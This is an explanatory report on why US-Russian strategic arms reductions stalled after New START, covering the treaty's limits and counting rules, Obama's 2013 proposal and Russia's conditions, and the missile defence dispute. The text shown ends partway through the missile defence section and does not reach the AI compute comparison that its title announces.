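# Why US-Russian strategic nuclear reductions stalled after New START, and whether AI compute caps would stall the same way

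## What did New START limit, and how had earlier cuts been agreed?

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited the long-range nuclear weapons each country could keep ready for use. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it on 8 April 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It belonged to a series of agreements between Washington and Moscow that began with SALT I in 1972. Each treaty since the end of the Cold War lowered the ceiling on strategic warheads, but the two governments never agreed a lower one after New START, and the reasons are still in dispute. Those reasons also bear on whether the United States and China could lower a cap on the computing power used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, if they one day agreed to one.

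### Three ceilings and a counting rule

"Strategic" nuclear weapons are those that can cross between continents. Both countries carry them on intercontinental ballistic missiles, which sit in underground silos or on large trucks, on ballistic missiles aboard submarines, and on heavy bombers. Article II of the *New START Treaty* gave each side seven years to come down to three limits:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads;
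- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers;
- 800 launchers, deployed and non-deployed together, where a launcher is a silo, a missile truck, a submarine's launch tube or a heavy bomber.

A missile counted as deployed if it was in a working launcher, and a missile warhead counted as deployed if it was on a deployed missile. The limit of 800 also covered empty launchers. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of the treaty's expiry, explains that a country with many empty silos and tubes could fill them quickly and "break out" of the other two limits. Each side chose its own mix of land missiles, submarines and bombers within the limits.

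The treaty counted the warheads actually on board each missile, so a missile built for eight warheads but carrying four counted as four. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it could carry. *The New START Treaty* (2019), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, explains that neither country keeps nuclear weapons aboard its bombers from day to day. Inspectors would therefore find none to count, so the negotiators chose an arbitrary number. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could choose a missile or three bombers at random and compare what they saw with the other side's declaration.

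When Obama and Medvedev opened the New START negotiations in April 2009, they deliberately limited the talks to strategic offensive arms, which left out missile defences, shorter-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage. All of these later became obstacles to a further cut.

### Deployed, stored and tactical warheads

The warhead limit therefore touched less than half of either country's usable arsenal. Governments keep exact numbers secret, and the best public figures are estimates by a small group of analysts at the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that they have since updated, give these figures for 2026:

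| Warheads, 2026 (estimates) | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed strategic | 1,670 | 1,796 |
| Deployed tactical | 100 | 0 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| Military stockpile (sum of the above) | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 |

Stored warheads still belong to the armed forces, which can return them to missiles and aircraft. Retired warheads are intact, but the military no longer plans to use them. Tactical nuclear weapons, also called non-strategic, are shorter-range arms that New START did not limit. Russia has far more of them than any other country. About 1,794 of its 2,604 stored warheads are tactical, and the other 810 or so are strategic. The American tactical weapons in the table are bombs at air bases in Europe.

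The figure for Russian tactical warheads is the least certain in the table. Most of the aircraft and missiles that can carry them can also carry conventional explosives, so counting launchers reveals little about the number of warheads, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, have low confidence in their estimate. The strategic figures are more reliable. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, estimated in 2026 that Russia had about 2,600 strategic warheads, almost exactly the sum of the analysts' deployed and stored figures.

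The deployed totals exceed 1,550 mainly because of the bomber rule. The analysts count bombs and cruise missiles at bomber bases as deployed, since crews could load them quickly, whereas the treaty counted the aircraft and not those weapons. The United States could therefore declare 1,419 warheads in March 2023, the last figure it published, while about 1,670 were deployed by the analysts' count. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, place about 300 weapons at American bomber bases. For Russia, the rule explains only part of the gap. The analysts put about 1,596 warheads on Russian missiles alone, slightly above the limit, although they believe that Russia has stayed within it. Russia has released no data since September 2022, when it declared 1,549, and outside estimates are not precise enough to settle a difference of a few dozen warheads.

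A country could meet New START's limit on deployed warheads by moving warheads from missiles into storage. Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Puts Obama's Fingerprint on Nuclear Weapons Policy* explained that Obama's 2013 proposal to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third would not in itself destroy a single warhead, although many newspapers had reported that the American arsenal would shrink by a third. American policy in 2013 was to keep enough warheads in reserve to put back those removed under New START if the international situation worsened. Dismantling warheads is a separate, slow process. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 a year on average in the 1990s and only 69 in 2023.

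Uploading means putting stored warheads back on missiles and bombers that carry fewer than they can hold. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia would need hours or days to upload its bombers, months for its submarine fleet and several years for its land-based missiles, and that uploading could raise its deployed force by up to 60 percent. Knox (2026), in the Union of Concerned Scientists paper *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, writes that both countries could add hundreds of weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. The United States appears able to double its force because it has more stored warheads than deployed ones. Russia's 810 stored strategic warheads would add about 45 percent, so doubling its force would require new production or a larger reserve than analysts have found.

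### Why the numbers matter: two states with silos and submarines

Suppose two rival states, North and South, each have 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead apiece, and five submarines, with 20 warheads apiece. Each state keeps two submarines at sea at all times. Satellites can photograph the silos and the submarines in port, but nobody can find the submarines at sea.

Suppose North strikes first at South's nuclear forces. Targeting an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities or industry is called counterforce. Warheads sometimes fail or miss, so North assigns two to every silo. That takes all 200 of its warheads and leaves none for the submarines in port. Even if North found a few more and every shot succeeded, South would still have 40 warheads at sea that it could fire at North's cities. This ability to retaliate with whatever survives is called a second strike. North would have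 used up its arsenal and left itself open to devastating retaliation. South can work this out too, so it has no reason to fire early in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons, and no pressing reason to build more. Strategic stability is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build.

If North now uploads 200 warheads from storage, putting two more on each silo missile, it will have 400 in all. It could then send two warheads at each of South's silos and a few at the ports, and still have nearly 200 to threaten South's cities if South retaliates. South would still have its 40 warheads at sea, which may be enough to deter North, but its leaders would have more to worry about. They may order their silo missiles to launch at the first warning of an attack, or upload in turn. North would also have more to lose from a first strike, because two of South's warheads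 could now destroy a silo holding three of North's. Both sides would have a reason to strike first, even though neither had built a new warhead or missile.

In this example, South's second strike depends entirely on its 40 warheads at sea. South would lose it if North could track the submarines or shoot down 40 incoming warheads, whatever warhead limits a treaty set. Russian officials therefore use "strategic stability" more broadly than American officials usually do, to include missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

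Real arsenals differ from North's and South's in ways that affect how each country judges its own safety. About 970 of the 1,370 warheads on American missiles, or some 70 percent, are on submarines. Russia has about 704 on submarines and 892 on land, so it depends more on weapons whose locations an enemy may know, although it can move some of its land missiles by truck. Counterforce is also part of actual policy. The American guidance of 2013 required "significant counterforce capabilities", in the same set of documents in which the United States announced that it would seek lower numbers.

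### The falling ceilings, 1991 to 2010

START I, which Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 31 July 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, when each had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. The *START 1 Treaty* also set lower limits within that total, including 1,540 warheads on "heavy" land-based missiles, which only the Soviet Union had and the United States considered destabilising. START II would have cut the total to 3,500 warheads but never took effect. In May 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Moscow Treaty (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2002), which required each country to hold no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads at the end of 2012 but did not limit missiles or bombers. New START then lowered the warhead ceiling to 1,550 and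 brought back limits on launchers.

| Treaty | Signed | Strategic warheads | Missiles and bombers | How warheads counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 | 1,600 | A fixed number for each type of missile and bomber |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700–2,200 | No limit | No agreed rule |
| New START | 2010 | 1,550 | 700 deployed; 800 launchers in all | Actual number on missiles; one per bomber |

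The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads about 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's ceiling of 2,200 and 74 percent below START I's ceiling of 6,000. These percentages are a poor guide to how many weapons left service, because each treaty counted warheads differently. Under START I, each missile usually counted as if it carried the largest load its type had ever flown in a test, while a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead even if it could carry sixteen or more weapons. Under the Moscow Treaty, each government used its own definition, and only the United States included weapons stored near its bombers.

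*The "New START" Agreement*, a sceptical 2010 commentary from New Paradigms Forum, used these differences to argue that the new cut might be tiny. A country already at the lower end of the Moscow range, 1,700 warheads, would have to remove only 150, less than nine percent. Under the bomber rule it might have to remove none. A country with 1,400 warheads on missiles, 300 weapons at its bomber bases and 50 bombers would have 1,700 warheads on the American reading of the Moscow Treaty, but only 1,450 under New START, and would already comply. The arithmetic is correct, so the last reduction was smaller than the ceilings suggest. The launcher limits were a more substantial change, since the Moscow Treaty had none.

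The change in counting also affected uploading, which means putting warheads back on missiles. Under START I, a partly loaded missile still counted as full unless the country had reduced its load through a formal procedure covering a whole base or all its submarines in an ocean. The ceiling therefore limited roughly what missiles could carry, whereas New START limited the warheads actually on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that in the talks that led to the Moscow Treaty, the United States had already sought the flexibility to restore warheads to its deployed forces if conditions warranted. The New START rule made a lower limit easier to accept because either side could reverse the reduction, but each side also had to consider the warheads the other held in reserve.

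### Limits met, and no lower limit

Both countries met the New START limits on time. The United States did so in August 2017, a State Department spokeswoman said in The Hill's *US, Russia say they are meeting nuclear arms treaty limits* (2018). On the deadline, 5 February 2018, Russia declared 1,444 warheads, 527 deployed missiles and bombers and 779 launchers in all, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Meet New START Limits* (2018). This put Russia more than 100 warheads under the ceiling. Kristensen's *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* (2018) observed that relations between the two countries were then at their lowest point since the Cold War.

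The negotiators had expected to go further. In the preamble, the two governments wrote of giving new impetus to the "step-by-step process of reducing and limiting nuclear arms" and later extending it to other countries, and the treaty's duration clause allowed for a later agreement to replace it. In 2021 they extended New START for the five years the text allowed, without changing its limits. They have negotiated no follow-on agreement since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026). From the signing in 2010 until the treaty lapsed, 1,550 deployed strategic warheads remained the lowest ceiling the two countries had ever agreed on.

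## What did the United States propose in 2013, and how did Russia answer?

New START's negotiators had expected a further round of cuts, and in June 2013 Obama proposed one. The United States would reduce its deployed strategic warheads to as much as a third below the treaty's limit if Russia did the same. Russian officials did not accept and instead set conditions, and by September the number of conditions had grown from one to seven.

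### The review behind the number

The proposal came out of a long official study of how many nuclear weapons the United States needed. In 2010 the Department of Defense had published a general statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review. After New START's ratification, Obama asked the Defense, State and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies to work out what deterrence required. He turned their findings into new guidance for military planners and announced it on 19 June 2013. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, he had concluded that the country could protect itself and its allies with up to one-third fewer deployed strategic weapons than New START allowed.

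The White House published the proposed cut only as a fraction. Lowering New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads by a third would leave a limit of 1,033. Analysts at the Federation of American Scientists inferred that the review had settled on 1,000 to 1,100.

Several judgements made the smaller force look sufficient. The administration considered a surprise attack that disarmed the United States "exceedingly remote". Obama therefore told the Pentagon to rely less on launch under attack, which means firing missiles after detecting an enemy's launch but before its warheads land. He also told it to plan for conventional weapons to take over some tasks of nuclear ones. In an earlier report to Congress, the Pentagon had concluded that even a surprise first strike by a Russian force well above New START's limits would have little or no effect on the American second strike, which implied that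 a small Russian advantage mattered little.

The guidance left most of the existing force structure in place. The United States would keep its land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and the ability to launch under attack. It would also keep counterforce targeting, and the Pentagon explicitly rejected "minimum deterrence", a strategy of holding only enough weapons to retaliate against a limited set of targets such as industry. Kristensen pointed out in *Falling Short of Prague*, a critique in *Arms Control Today*, that counterforce requires more weapons, and more accurate ones, and so works against reductions.

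The reserve of stored warheads also remained. It allowed uploads and insured against a fault in one type of warhead. Under the new guidance, a single reserve sized for such faults would serve both purposes. Kristensen could not tell whether this would lead to real reductions. In the meantime, a one-third cut would probably add about 500 warheads to the reserve. He warned that Russian planners would see a growing reserve as a way to exceed New START's limits in a crisis.

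### The Berlin speech

Obama presented the proposal at the Brandenburg Gate on the day he released the guidance. The White House transcript, *President Obama Speaks to the People of Berlin* (2013), shows that he spent only a few sentences of the 28-minute speech on it. He said he intended to seek "negotiated cuts with Russia" in strategic weapons and to work with NATO allies towards "bold reductions" in American and Russian tactical weapons in Europe. He gave no figure for the tactical cut and no timetable for either, and he did not mention launchers, missile defence or conventional weapons.

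The tactical half of the offer had little substance. The review had not examined American weapons in Europe, and the White House said that NATO must decide on any change to them, so a single ally could block it, as Kristensen noted. A commentary in The Moscow Times (2013) estimated that Russia had about 2,000 tactical weapons. Russian officials had long refused to discuss limits on these until the United States removed its 180 or so bombs from Europe and NATO dismantled the bombs' storage sites. NATO would consider reductions only if Russia took reciprocal steps.

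### Objections and support in the United States

Obama also faced opposition at home. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one. In March 2011, 41 senators had written to him with concerns about going below New START's limits. Kelly Ayotte, a Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the new proposal "misguided and dangerous" and said Putin would see it as weakness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama seeks further cuts to U.S., Russia nuclear arsenals*. Obama preferred a treaty, but the newspaper reported that he had left open a nonbinding reciprocal agreement, which would not need Senate approval.

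In *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Spring (2013) accused Obama of choosing the number of weapons first and using the review to justify it. His evidence was weak. He cited July 2010 testimony by General Kevin Chilton, then head of Strategic Command, that the arsenal was "exactly what is needed today", but the review had not yet begun. He also cited Obama's remark in Seoul, more than a year before the Berlin speech, that the country already had more nuclear weapons than it needed. Obama could have said this because he had already made up his mind, or because the review was already leading to that conclusion.

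Spring made a stronger argument about counterforce. The George W. Bush administration had concluded that it needed 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads, partly to destroy hardened and deeply buried targets. Obama kept counterforce but cut the number, and the White House did not explain which targets the United States could now leave out. Kristensen, who wanted deeper cuts, saw the same tension but concluded that the United States should give up counterforce. Spring also warned that a smaller force would give an enemy fewer targets to hit, possibly 99 percent fewer. That figure assumes the United States would remove all its land-based missiles, which the guidance did not propose.

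Supporters thought 1,000 warheads were more than enough. *Obama's Key Nuclear Deal with Russia*, a July 2013 op-ed from Brookings, a Washington research institute, doubted that any sensible war plan would use more than tens of warheads. It estimated that the United States would save $2 billion to $3 billion a year. It also argued that counterforce planning is circular, because each side keeps weapons in order to destroy the other's weapons. A country that needs 200 warheads to attack its rival's 100 silos would need only 134 if the rival closed 33 of them. Mutual cuts can therefore reduce what both sides need, but only if they remove targets. The United States and Russia could have met a lower warhead limit without closing any silos.

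The same authors accepted some of the critics' points. They thought a future agreement should ideally cover tactical and stored warheads, and that countries with medium-sized arsenals should promise not to expand them in the meantime. They also expected Russia to resist at first, writing that Russians often say "no, no, no" until they say "yes".

### Russia's answers, May to September 2013

Russia set its first condition before the Berlin speech. On 27 May 2013, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told Voice of Russia radio that Russia could not "endlessly negotiate" reductions with the United States while other countries strengthened their nuclear and missile forces. RIA Novosti's *Russia Calls For Multilateral Nuclear Cuts* (2013) reported that he called a multilateral process a growing priority.

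Obama told Putin of his plan at the G8 summit in Northern Ireland, days before the speech. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later gave the Russian side's account of the conversation in a television interview, which Business Recorder reported. He said Putin replied that any talks must take into account every factor that influenced strategic stability, "without exception", and that Obama said he understood.

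Three Russian leaders spoke on 19 June, the day of the speech:

- **Dmitry Rogozin**, the deputy prime minister in charge of the defence industry, asked how Russia could take the idea of cuts seriously while the United States was building up its ability to intercept Russian missiles, The Hindu reported. He also compared the Obama years with those of Mikhail Gorbachev, when, he said, Moscow had signed "reckless and foul treaties", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Obama's Nuclear Cuts Initiative Meets Frosty Response in Moscow*.
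- **Yuri Ushakov**, Putin's foreign policy aide, said that all countries with nuclear weapons should take part. The situation, he told TASS, was far from that of the 1960s and 1970s, when only two countries negotiated.
- **Vladimir Putin** did not respond to the offer directly. He said that Russia could not allow anyone to upset the system of strategic deterrence or make its nuclear forces less effective. He also named two worries: high-precision conventional weapons and American missile defence.

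The next day Lavrov told the television channel Rossiya 24 that further cuts would have to take account of missile defence and new American non-nuclear weapons, and that the talks must include other nuclear powers, according to RIA Novosti's *Moscow Links More Nuclear Cuts to Missile Defense* (2013). On 21 June he named prompt global strike, the American plans for non-nuclear weapons able to hit any target on Earth in about an hour, according to the Associated Press' *Russia* (2013). Brookings' *Moscow Should Stop Stonewalling on Arms Cuts* quotes him as saying on 22 June that other countries should be included because further cuts would bring Russia and the United States down to levels "comparable to the nuclear arsenals" of other states.

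In the newspaper *Kommersant* on 20 June, Ryabkov promised to study the offer thoroughly and gave the longest list that month of issues Moscow would weigh. Interfax's *Russia to take time to thoroughly analyze Obama's arms cuts proposal* (2013) reported that these were missile defence, non-nuclear precision weapons, the possible placement of weapons in space and some countries' refusal to join key arms control agreements.

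On 26 September Alexei Karpov, a Foreign Ministry disarmament official, told a UN conference that the two countries must carry out New START and prove that it worked before disarming further. Interfax's *New START treaty must be implemented before further nuclear disarmament moves* (2013) quotes him also citing imbalances in conventional forces and uncertainty over the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States had signed but not ratified. On tactical weapons, he repeated that the American bombs should return home first. He also wanted NATO to stop involving its non-nuclear members in practising the use of nuclear weapons.

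These statements contain seven separate conditions for further strategic cuts. The United States could have met only some of them on its own.

| Condition | Who raised it | Could Washington meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Other nuclear-armed states take part | Ryabkov, Ushakov, Lavrov, Karpov | No. Each of those states would have to agree |
| Missile defence | Rogozin, Putin, Lavrov, Ryabkov, Karpov | Yes, by limiting its own system |
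| Long-range conventional weapons | Putin, Lavrov, Ryabkov, Karpov | Largely, by limiting its own |
| Weapons in space | Lavrov, Ryabkov, Karpov | Partly. Other countries could deploy them too |
| Wider acceptance of arms control treaties, including the test ban | Ryabkov, Karpov | Partly, by ratifying the test ban |
| Imbalances in conventional forces | Karpov | No. Karpov linked them to regional conflicts |
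| New START carried out first | Karpov | No. Both countries had until 2018 |

The officials were inconsistent about how strict these conditions were. Ryabkov told RIA Novosti that no discussion of cuts was possible before an "acceptable solution" on missile defence, the Los Angeles Times reported. In *Kommersant* he described missile defence as one of several factors Moscow would consider. Lavrov's position fell between the two, since he wanted the talks to cover missile defence and conventional weapons. His version could have led to a broader negotiation, whereas a demand to solve missile defence first would have stopped talks from starting.

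### What did Russia stand to gain?

Under New START, the two countries exchanged figures on their forces every six months. In the table, "launchers" means deployed missiles and heavy bombers. The March 2013 figures, which both governments had when Obama spoke, come from the State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2013). The other figures come from Inside Defense, *September 2013 New START data* (2013), and Kristensen, *New START Treaty Count*.

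| Date | US warheads | US launchers | Russian warheads | Russian launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange, 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,537 | 521 |
| March 2013 | 1,654 | 792 | 1,480 | 492 |
| September 2013 | 1,688 | 809 | 1,400 | 473 |
| March 2015 | 1,597 | 785 | 1,582 | 515 |
| Limit from February 2018 | 1,550 | 700 | 1,550 | 700 |

Russia was already under both New START ceilings, and its forces were shrinking as its Soviet-era missiles neared retirement. The United States still had to remove 104 warheads and 92 launchers to comply. Russia may therefore have had little to gain from another treaty.

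The warhead figures do not support that conclusion. With both sides at 1,033 warheads, the United States would have removed 517 beyond what New START required. Russia was already below the treaty's ceiling, so it would have removed fewer: 447 from its March 2013 force, or 367 from its September one.

The gap in launchers strengthens the argument. In March 2013 the United States had 300 more launchers than Russia, and by September it had 336 more. Russia made up for this by putting more warheads on each missile, averaging about three per launcher against two for the United States. Lowering only the warhead limit would have forced Russia to put fewer warheads on each missile. With 492 launchers, it could have kept about 2.1 warheads on each. The United States, with 700 launchers, would have had about 1.5 on each, with some 500 extra warheads in storage and plenty of room to put them back. Russia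 would have lost its way of making up for the American lead in launchers, and that lead would have remained.

Kristensen therefore wrote in *New START Data* that the next agreement should trade fewer American launchers for fewer warheads on each Russian missile. Obama's offer did not rule out such a trade, but neither the speech nor the fact sheet proposed one. The State Department's breakdown of the American total included 24 B-52G bombers, an old type that no longer had a nuclear mission. Without them, the March gap shrinks slightly to 276.

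Analysts at the time expected the gap to widen. In October 2013, *New START Data Shows Russia Reducing, US Increasing Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen 2013) estimated that Russia might fall to about 430 launchers by 2018. A memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study Russia and its neighbours, cited a forecast that the United States would have three times as many missiles as Russia between 2020 and 2028. Kristensen's estimate proved too low. Russia had 527 launchers in February 2018, when the limit for the United States was 700. But the Russian government had to decide in 2013, and the expected shortage of missiles gave it a reason either to accept a lower limit, which would bring the Americans down too and save money on new missiles, as the Brookings analysts hoped, or to build more missiles.

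Russia chose to build missiles. The memo's author thought Moscow would find producing more of them easier than catching up with the United States in precision conventional weapons. Russia's arms manufacturers also had an interest in this choice. Kristensen observed that the gap in launchers helped them argue for larger budgets, and Rogozin, who ridiculed the offer, oversaw them. Russia was also putting several warheads on each of its new land-based missiles, which a limit near 1,000 warheads would have constrained.

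### Bargaining positions or real fears?

*Russia and President Obama's disarmament initiative*, published by OSW, a Warsaw institute that studies Russia, interpreted the conditions as a negotiating tactic. It argued that Moscow did not want further cuts but wanted to use talks about them as a bargaining chip, since disarmament was a priority for Obama and he might make concessions elsewhere to achieve it. In OSW's view, Moscow's main aim was to stop the United States from placing interceptors in Romania and Poland. The paper also noted that Putin and his chief of staff, Sergei Ivanov, added to the pressure in the same week by criticising the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range land-based missiles.

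Others thought that Russia was looking for reasons to refuse, so no concession would have produced a deal. The Russian strategist Sergey Karaganov had written in 2012 that the campaign against European missile defence gave Moscow a "convenient and credible excuse" to reject further reductions. According to the PONARS Eurasia memo, Russia would probably have found other objections if the disputes over missile defence and precision weapons had disappeared. The Brookings article *Moscow Should Stop Stonewalling on Arms Cuts* called Russia's demand for multilateral talks a "new pretext", found after Washington offered a missile defence transparency agreement in April 2013. But the demand was older than the article implied, since both governments had written the aim of extending reductions to other countries into New START's preamble in 2010.

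There is also good evidence that Russia's fear was real. According to an August article in The Moscow Times (2013), many Russians believed that a conventional attack with precision weapons could damage their nuclear forces as badly as a nuclear strike, and saw tactical nuclear weapons as a way to offset NATO's conventional strength. Russian strategists had expressed similar worries since at least 2011. Putin made his remarks on 19 June at a meeting about Russia's air and space defences, to which the government had allotted about 3.4 trillion roubles, a fifth of its budget for rearming the army and navy, TASS reported. The government would have had less reason to spend so much if it were only pretending to fear attack from the air, though the money also went to an influential industry.

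American policy gave these fears some basis. Obama's guidance justified fewer nuclear weapons partly on the ground that conventional weapons and missile defences could fill some of the same roles. Russia wanted to keep more than 1,000 warheads partly because of the same developments that allowed the United States to feel safe with that number.

Russia may have sincerely held these fears and also used them to bargain. It is harder to tell whether Moscow would have accepted cuts in return for limits on missile defence or conventional weapons. None of the Russian officials quoted here named a number of interceptors or missiles that would have satisfied them, which suggests that they were in no hurry to negotiate. The condition that other nuclear states join looks most like a refusal, because Washington could not fulfil it, whereas it had something to offer on missile defence and conventional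 weapons. Some media reported that Washington expected an answer before a summit in Moscow that September, but Obama cancelled the meeting, so the two presidents never discussed a specific trade there.

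## Why did missile defence stand in the way?

Five of the six Russian officials who answered Obama's 2013 offer raised missile defence, more than raised any other condition. A missile defence system tracks an incoming missile with satellites and radars and fires an interceptor to destroy it in flight. A good enough system could stop the warheads that Russia would need for a second strike. Moscow worried most about the European Phased Adaptive Approach, which Obama began in 2009 to protect Europe from Iranian missiles. Sankaran wrote in a 2013 article, *Missile Defense Against Iran Without Threatening Russia*, that all American efforts since New START to negotiate further cuts had stalled over Russian concerns about this system.

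### From the ABM Treaty to New START

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. A 1974 amendment limited each side to 100 interceptors at a single site. A country that faces a strong defence needs more warheads to be sure some will get through, so limits on defences made limits on warheads easier to accept.

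George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because he wanted a wider defence against smaller missile powers. The next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II. But the withdrawal did not end reductions. Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty about three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, when both knew it was coming, and New START followed in 2010.

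Russia demanded a clause in New START restricting the American missile shield in Europe but failed to get one, The Moscow Times reported when the presidents signed the treaty. It settled for a preamble in which the two governments recognised that the relationship between offensive and defensive arms would become more important as nuclear arsenals shrank, and declared that "current" defences did not undermine either side's offensive forces. The word "current" suited both governments because it set no limit on future American defences and left Moscow free to object to them. The treaty's only binding rule on missile defence barred both countries from putting interceptors in long-range missile launchers or long-range missiles in interceptor launchers.

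Each government also issued its own statement on 7 April 2010, the day before the signing (U.S. Department of Defense, 2010). Russia declared that the treaty could work only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in quality or quantity. It said that a build-up that threatened its strategic forces would be one of the "extraordinary events" that allowed a country to withdraw, but it did not specify how large that build-up would have to be. The United States replied that it did not intend its defences to affect the strategic balance with Russia, and that it would continue to improve and deploy them against limited attacks. The Soviet Union had made a similar declaration about START I in 1991, and that treaty had survived.

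### The European plan

Bush had proposed placing ten large interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic. Obama cancelled that plan in September 2009, a decision that Medvedev later said had opened the way to New START. The replacement relied on the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), a smaller interceptor that can be launched from land or from US Navy ships with the Aegis radar system. The United States planned to introduce faster versions in four phases. Sankaran gives the dates and most of the speeds below. The rest come from a 2012 report by Russian experts, summarised in Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russian Report Questions Missile Defense Myths* (2012).

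| Phase | Planned date | Interceptor | Top speed, km per second | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2011 | SM-3 IA | 3.5 at most | Ships in the Mediterranean |
| 2 | 2015 | SM-3 IB | 3.5 at most | 24 in Romania |
| 3 | 2018 | SM-3 IIA | About 4.5 | 24 in Poland |
| 4 | About 2022 | SM-3 IIB | 5.5 | Poland |

Russian complaints centred on the fourth phase. A speaker at Brookings (2012) explained that its interceptors were supposed to stop simple intercontinental missiles from Iran, giving the United States itself some protection. Such interceptors might also reach Russian missiles.

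### The NATO-Russia talks, 2010 to 2013

For a time, the two sides hoped to solve the problem by building defences together. When NATO's leaders and Medvedev met in Lisbon on 20 November 2010, they agreed to assess missile threats jointly, to "discuss pursuing missile defence cooperation" and to review, in June 2011, a joint study of how it might work (The White House, *NATO-Russia Council Joint Statement*).

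Medvedev proposed a single European missile defence system, with each country responsible for one sector and a legally binding equal role for Russia. In May 2012, the chief of Russia's General Staff showed a slide that made the military purpose clearer. Russia's sector would have covered the Baltic states, parts of Poland and most of Norway. This would have kept Russia's long-range missiles out of reach of NATO's interceptors and left NATO dependent on Russia to defend some of its members.

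NATO wanted two separate systems that shared information. In June 2011 its secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, told the Russian news agency Interfax that NATO "cannot outsource to nonmembers" its duty of collective defence (Levy, *NATO rejects Russian missile-defense proposal*). Two days of meetings brought no agreement, though Rasmussen thought the two sides were coming closer and spoke of "two independent systems with one goal" (NATO 2011). According to The Moscow Times, the Russian defence minister, Anatoly Serdyukov, said the idea of linked shields "doesn't suit us" and could start a new arms race.

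Without a joint system, Moscow focused on a second demand, a legally binding guarantee that the American system would not target Russian missiles. Rasmussen answered that complicated legal formulas would be difficult to agree and ratify among 29 countries, according to AFP's *NATO chief rejects Russia's missile defence proposal* (2011). He offered a political commitment that neither side's system would upset the strategic balance, and a joint centre for sharing early-warning data. After meeting Obama in Honolulu in November 2011, Medvedev told supporters that the Americans had been "utterly candid" that they would sign nothing legally binding, TASS reported.

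On 23 November 2011 Medvedev addressed the Russian public in a speech that the Kremlin published. He announced five measures:

- put an early-warning radar in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, on combat alert;
- strengthen the air and space defences that protect Russia's nuclear forces;
- fit new missiles with better means of getting through defences;
- prepare ways to disable the American system's data and guidance links;
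- if these proved insufficient, place modern offensive weapons in the west and south of Russia, including Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad.

Medvedev also reserved the right to stop further disarmament and to leave New START. He kept the offer of talks open, but *Medvedev's Statement on Missile Defense Might Postpone Russia Dialogue Until 2013*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, interpreted the speech as a decision to put off serious negotiation until after the American election. He weakened his argument against the system by calling the plans to disable it "adequate, effective, and low-cost". If they were, the system could not have put Russia's second strike in much danger.

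On 15 March 2013, after Obama's re-election, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel cancelled the plan's fourth phase, the part Moscow disliked most. The administration gave technical and financial reasons and did not present the decision as part of a bargain. Officials hoped that Russia would reciprocate, but it did not. General Valery Gerasimov, the new chief of the General Staff, said that Russia still could not be sure the system had no "anti-Russian potential", according to Weitz (2013). In June, Lavrov said that the change did not address Russia's concerns because the system "remains global" and its parts were going up around Russia's borders, RIA Novosti reported.

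In April the United States offered a transparency agreement. Each country would tell the other how many interceptors and other main components it planned to have, so that each could calculate whether a serious threat was developing. Russia expressed interest and promised a counterproposal, but kept asking for the legal guarantee. According to a September Brookings commentary, Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, brought no counterproposal to Washington in May. The Russian foreign and defence ministers had nothing new to say on the subject in August.

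### A guarantee that neither side could accept

A binding guarantee had almost no chance in the Senate. When senators approved New START, they stated in their resolution that they would accept no limits on missile defence, and a new treaty would have needed the votes of Republicans who strongly opposed such limits. The Obama administration also objected. In March 2012 its envoy, Ellen Tauscher, said that the United States "will not accept limitations on the capabilities and numbers" of its missile defences, or on where it sent its Aegis ships, which also had other missions.

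When Russia asked for a guarantee, it meant limits of this kind. Medvedev wanted "specific military-technical criteria" that would let Russia judge whether the United States was keeping its promises. Sankaran reports that, according to Russian experts, these might require the United States to alter its radar software, keep Aegis ships away from the flight paths of Russian missiles and admit Russian observers to its sites, with some means of monitoring these measures. Tauscher said that Moscow also wanted to know when ships entered certain waters and when an interceptor reached a certain speed.

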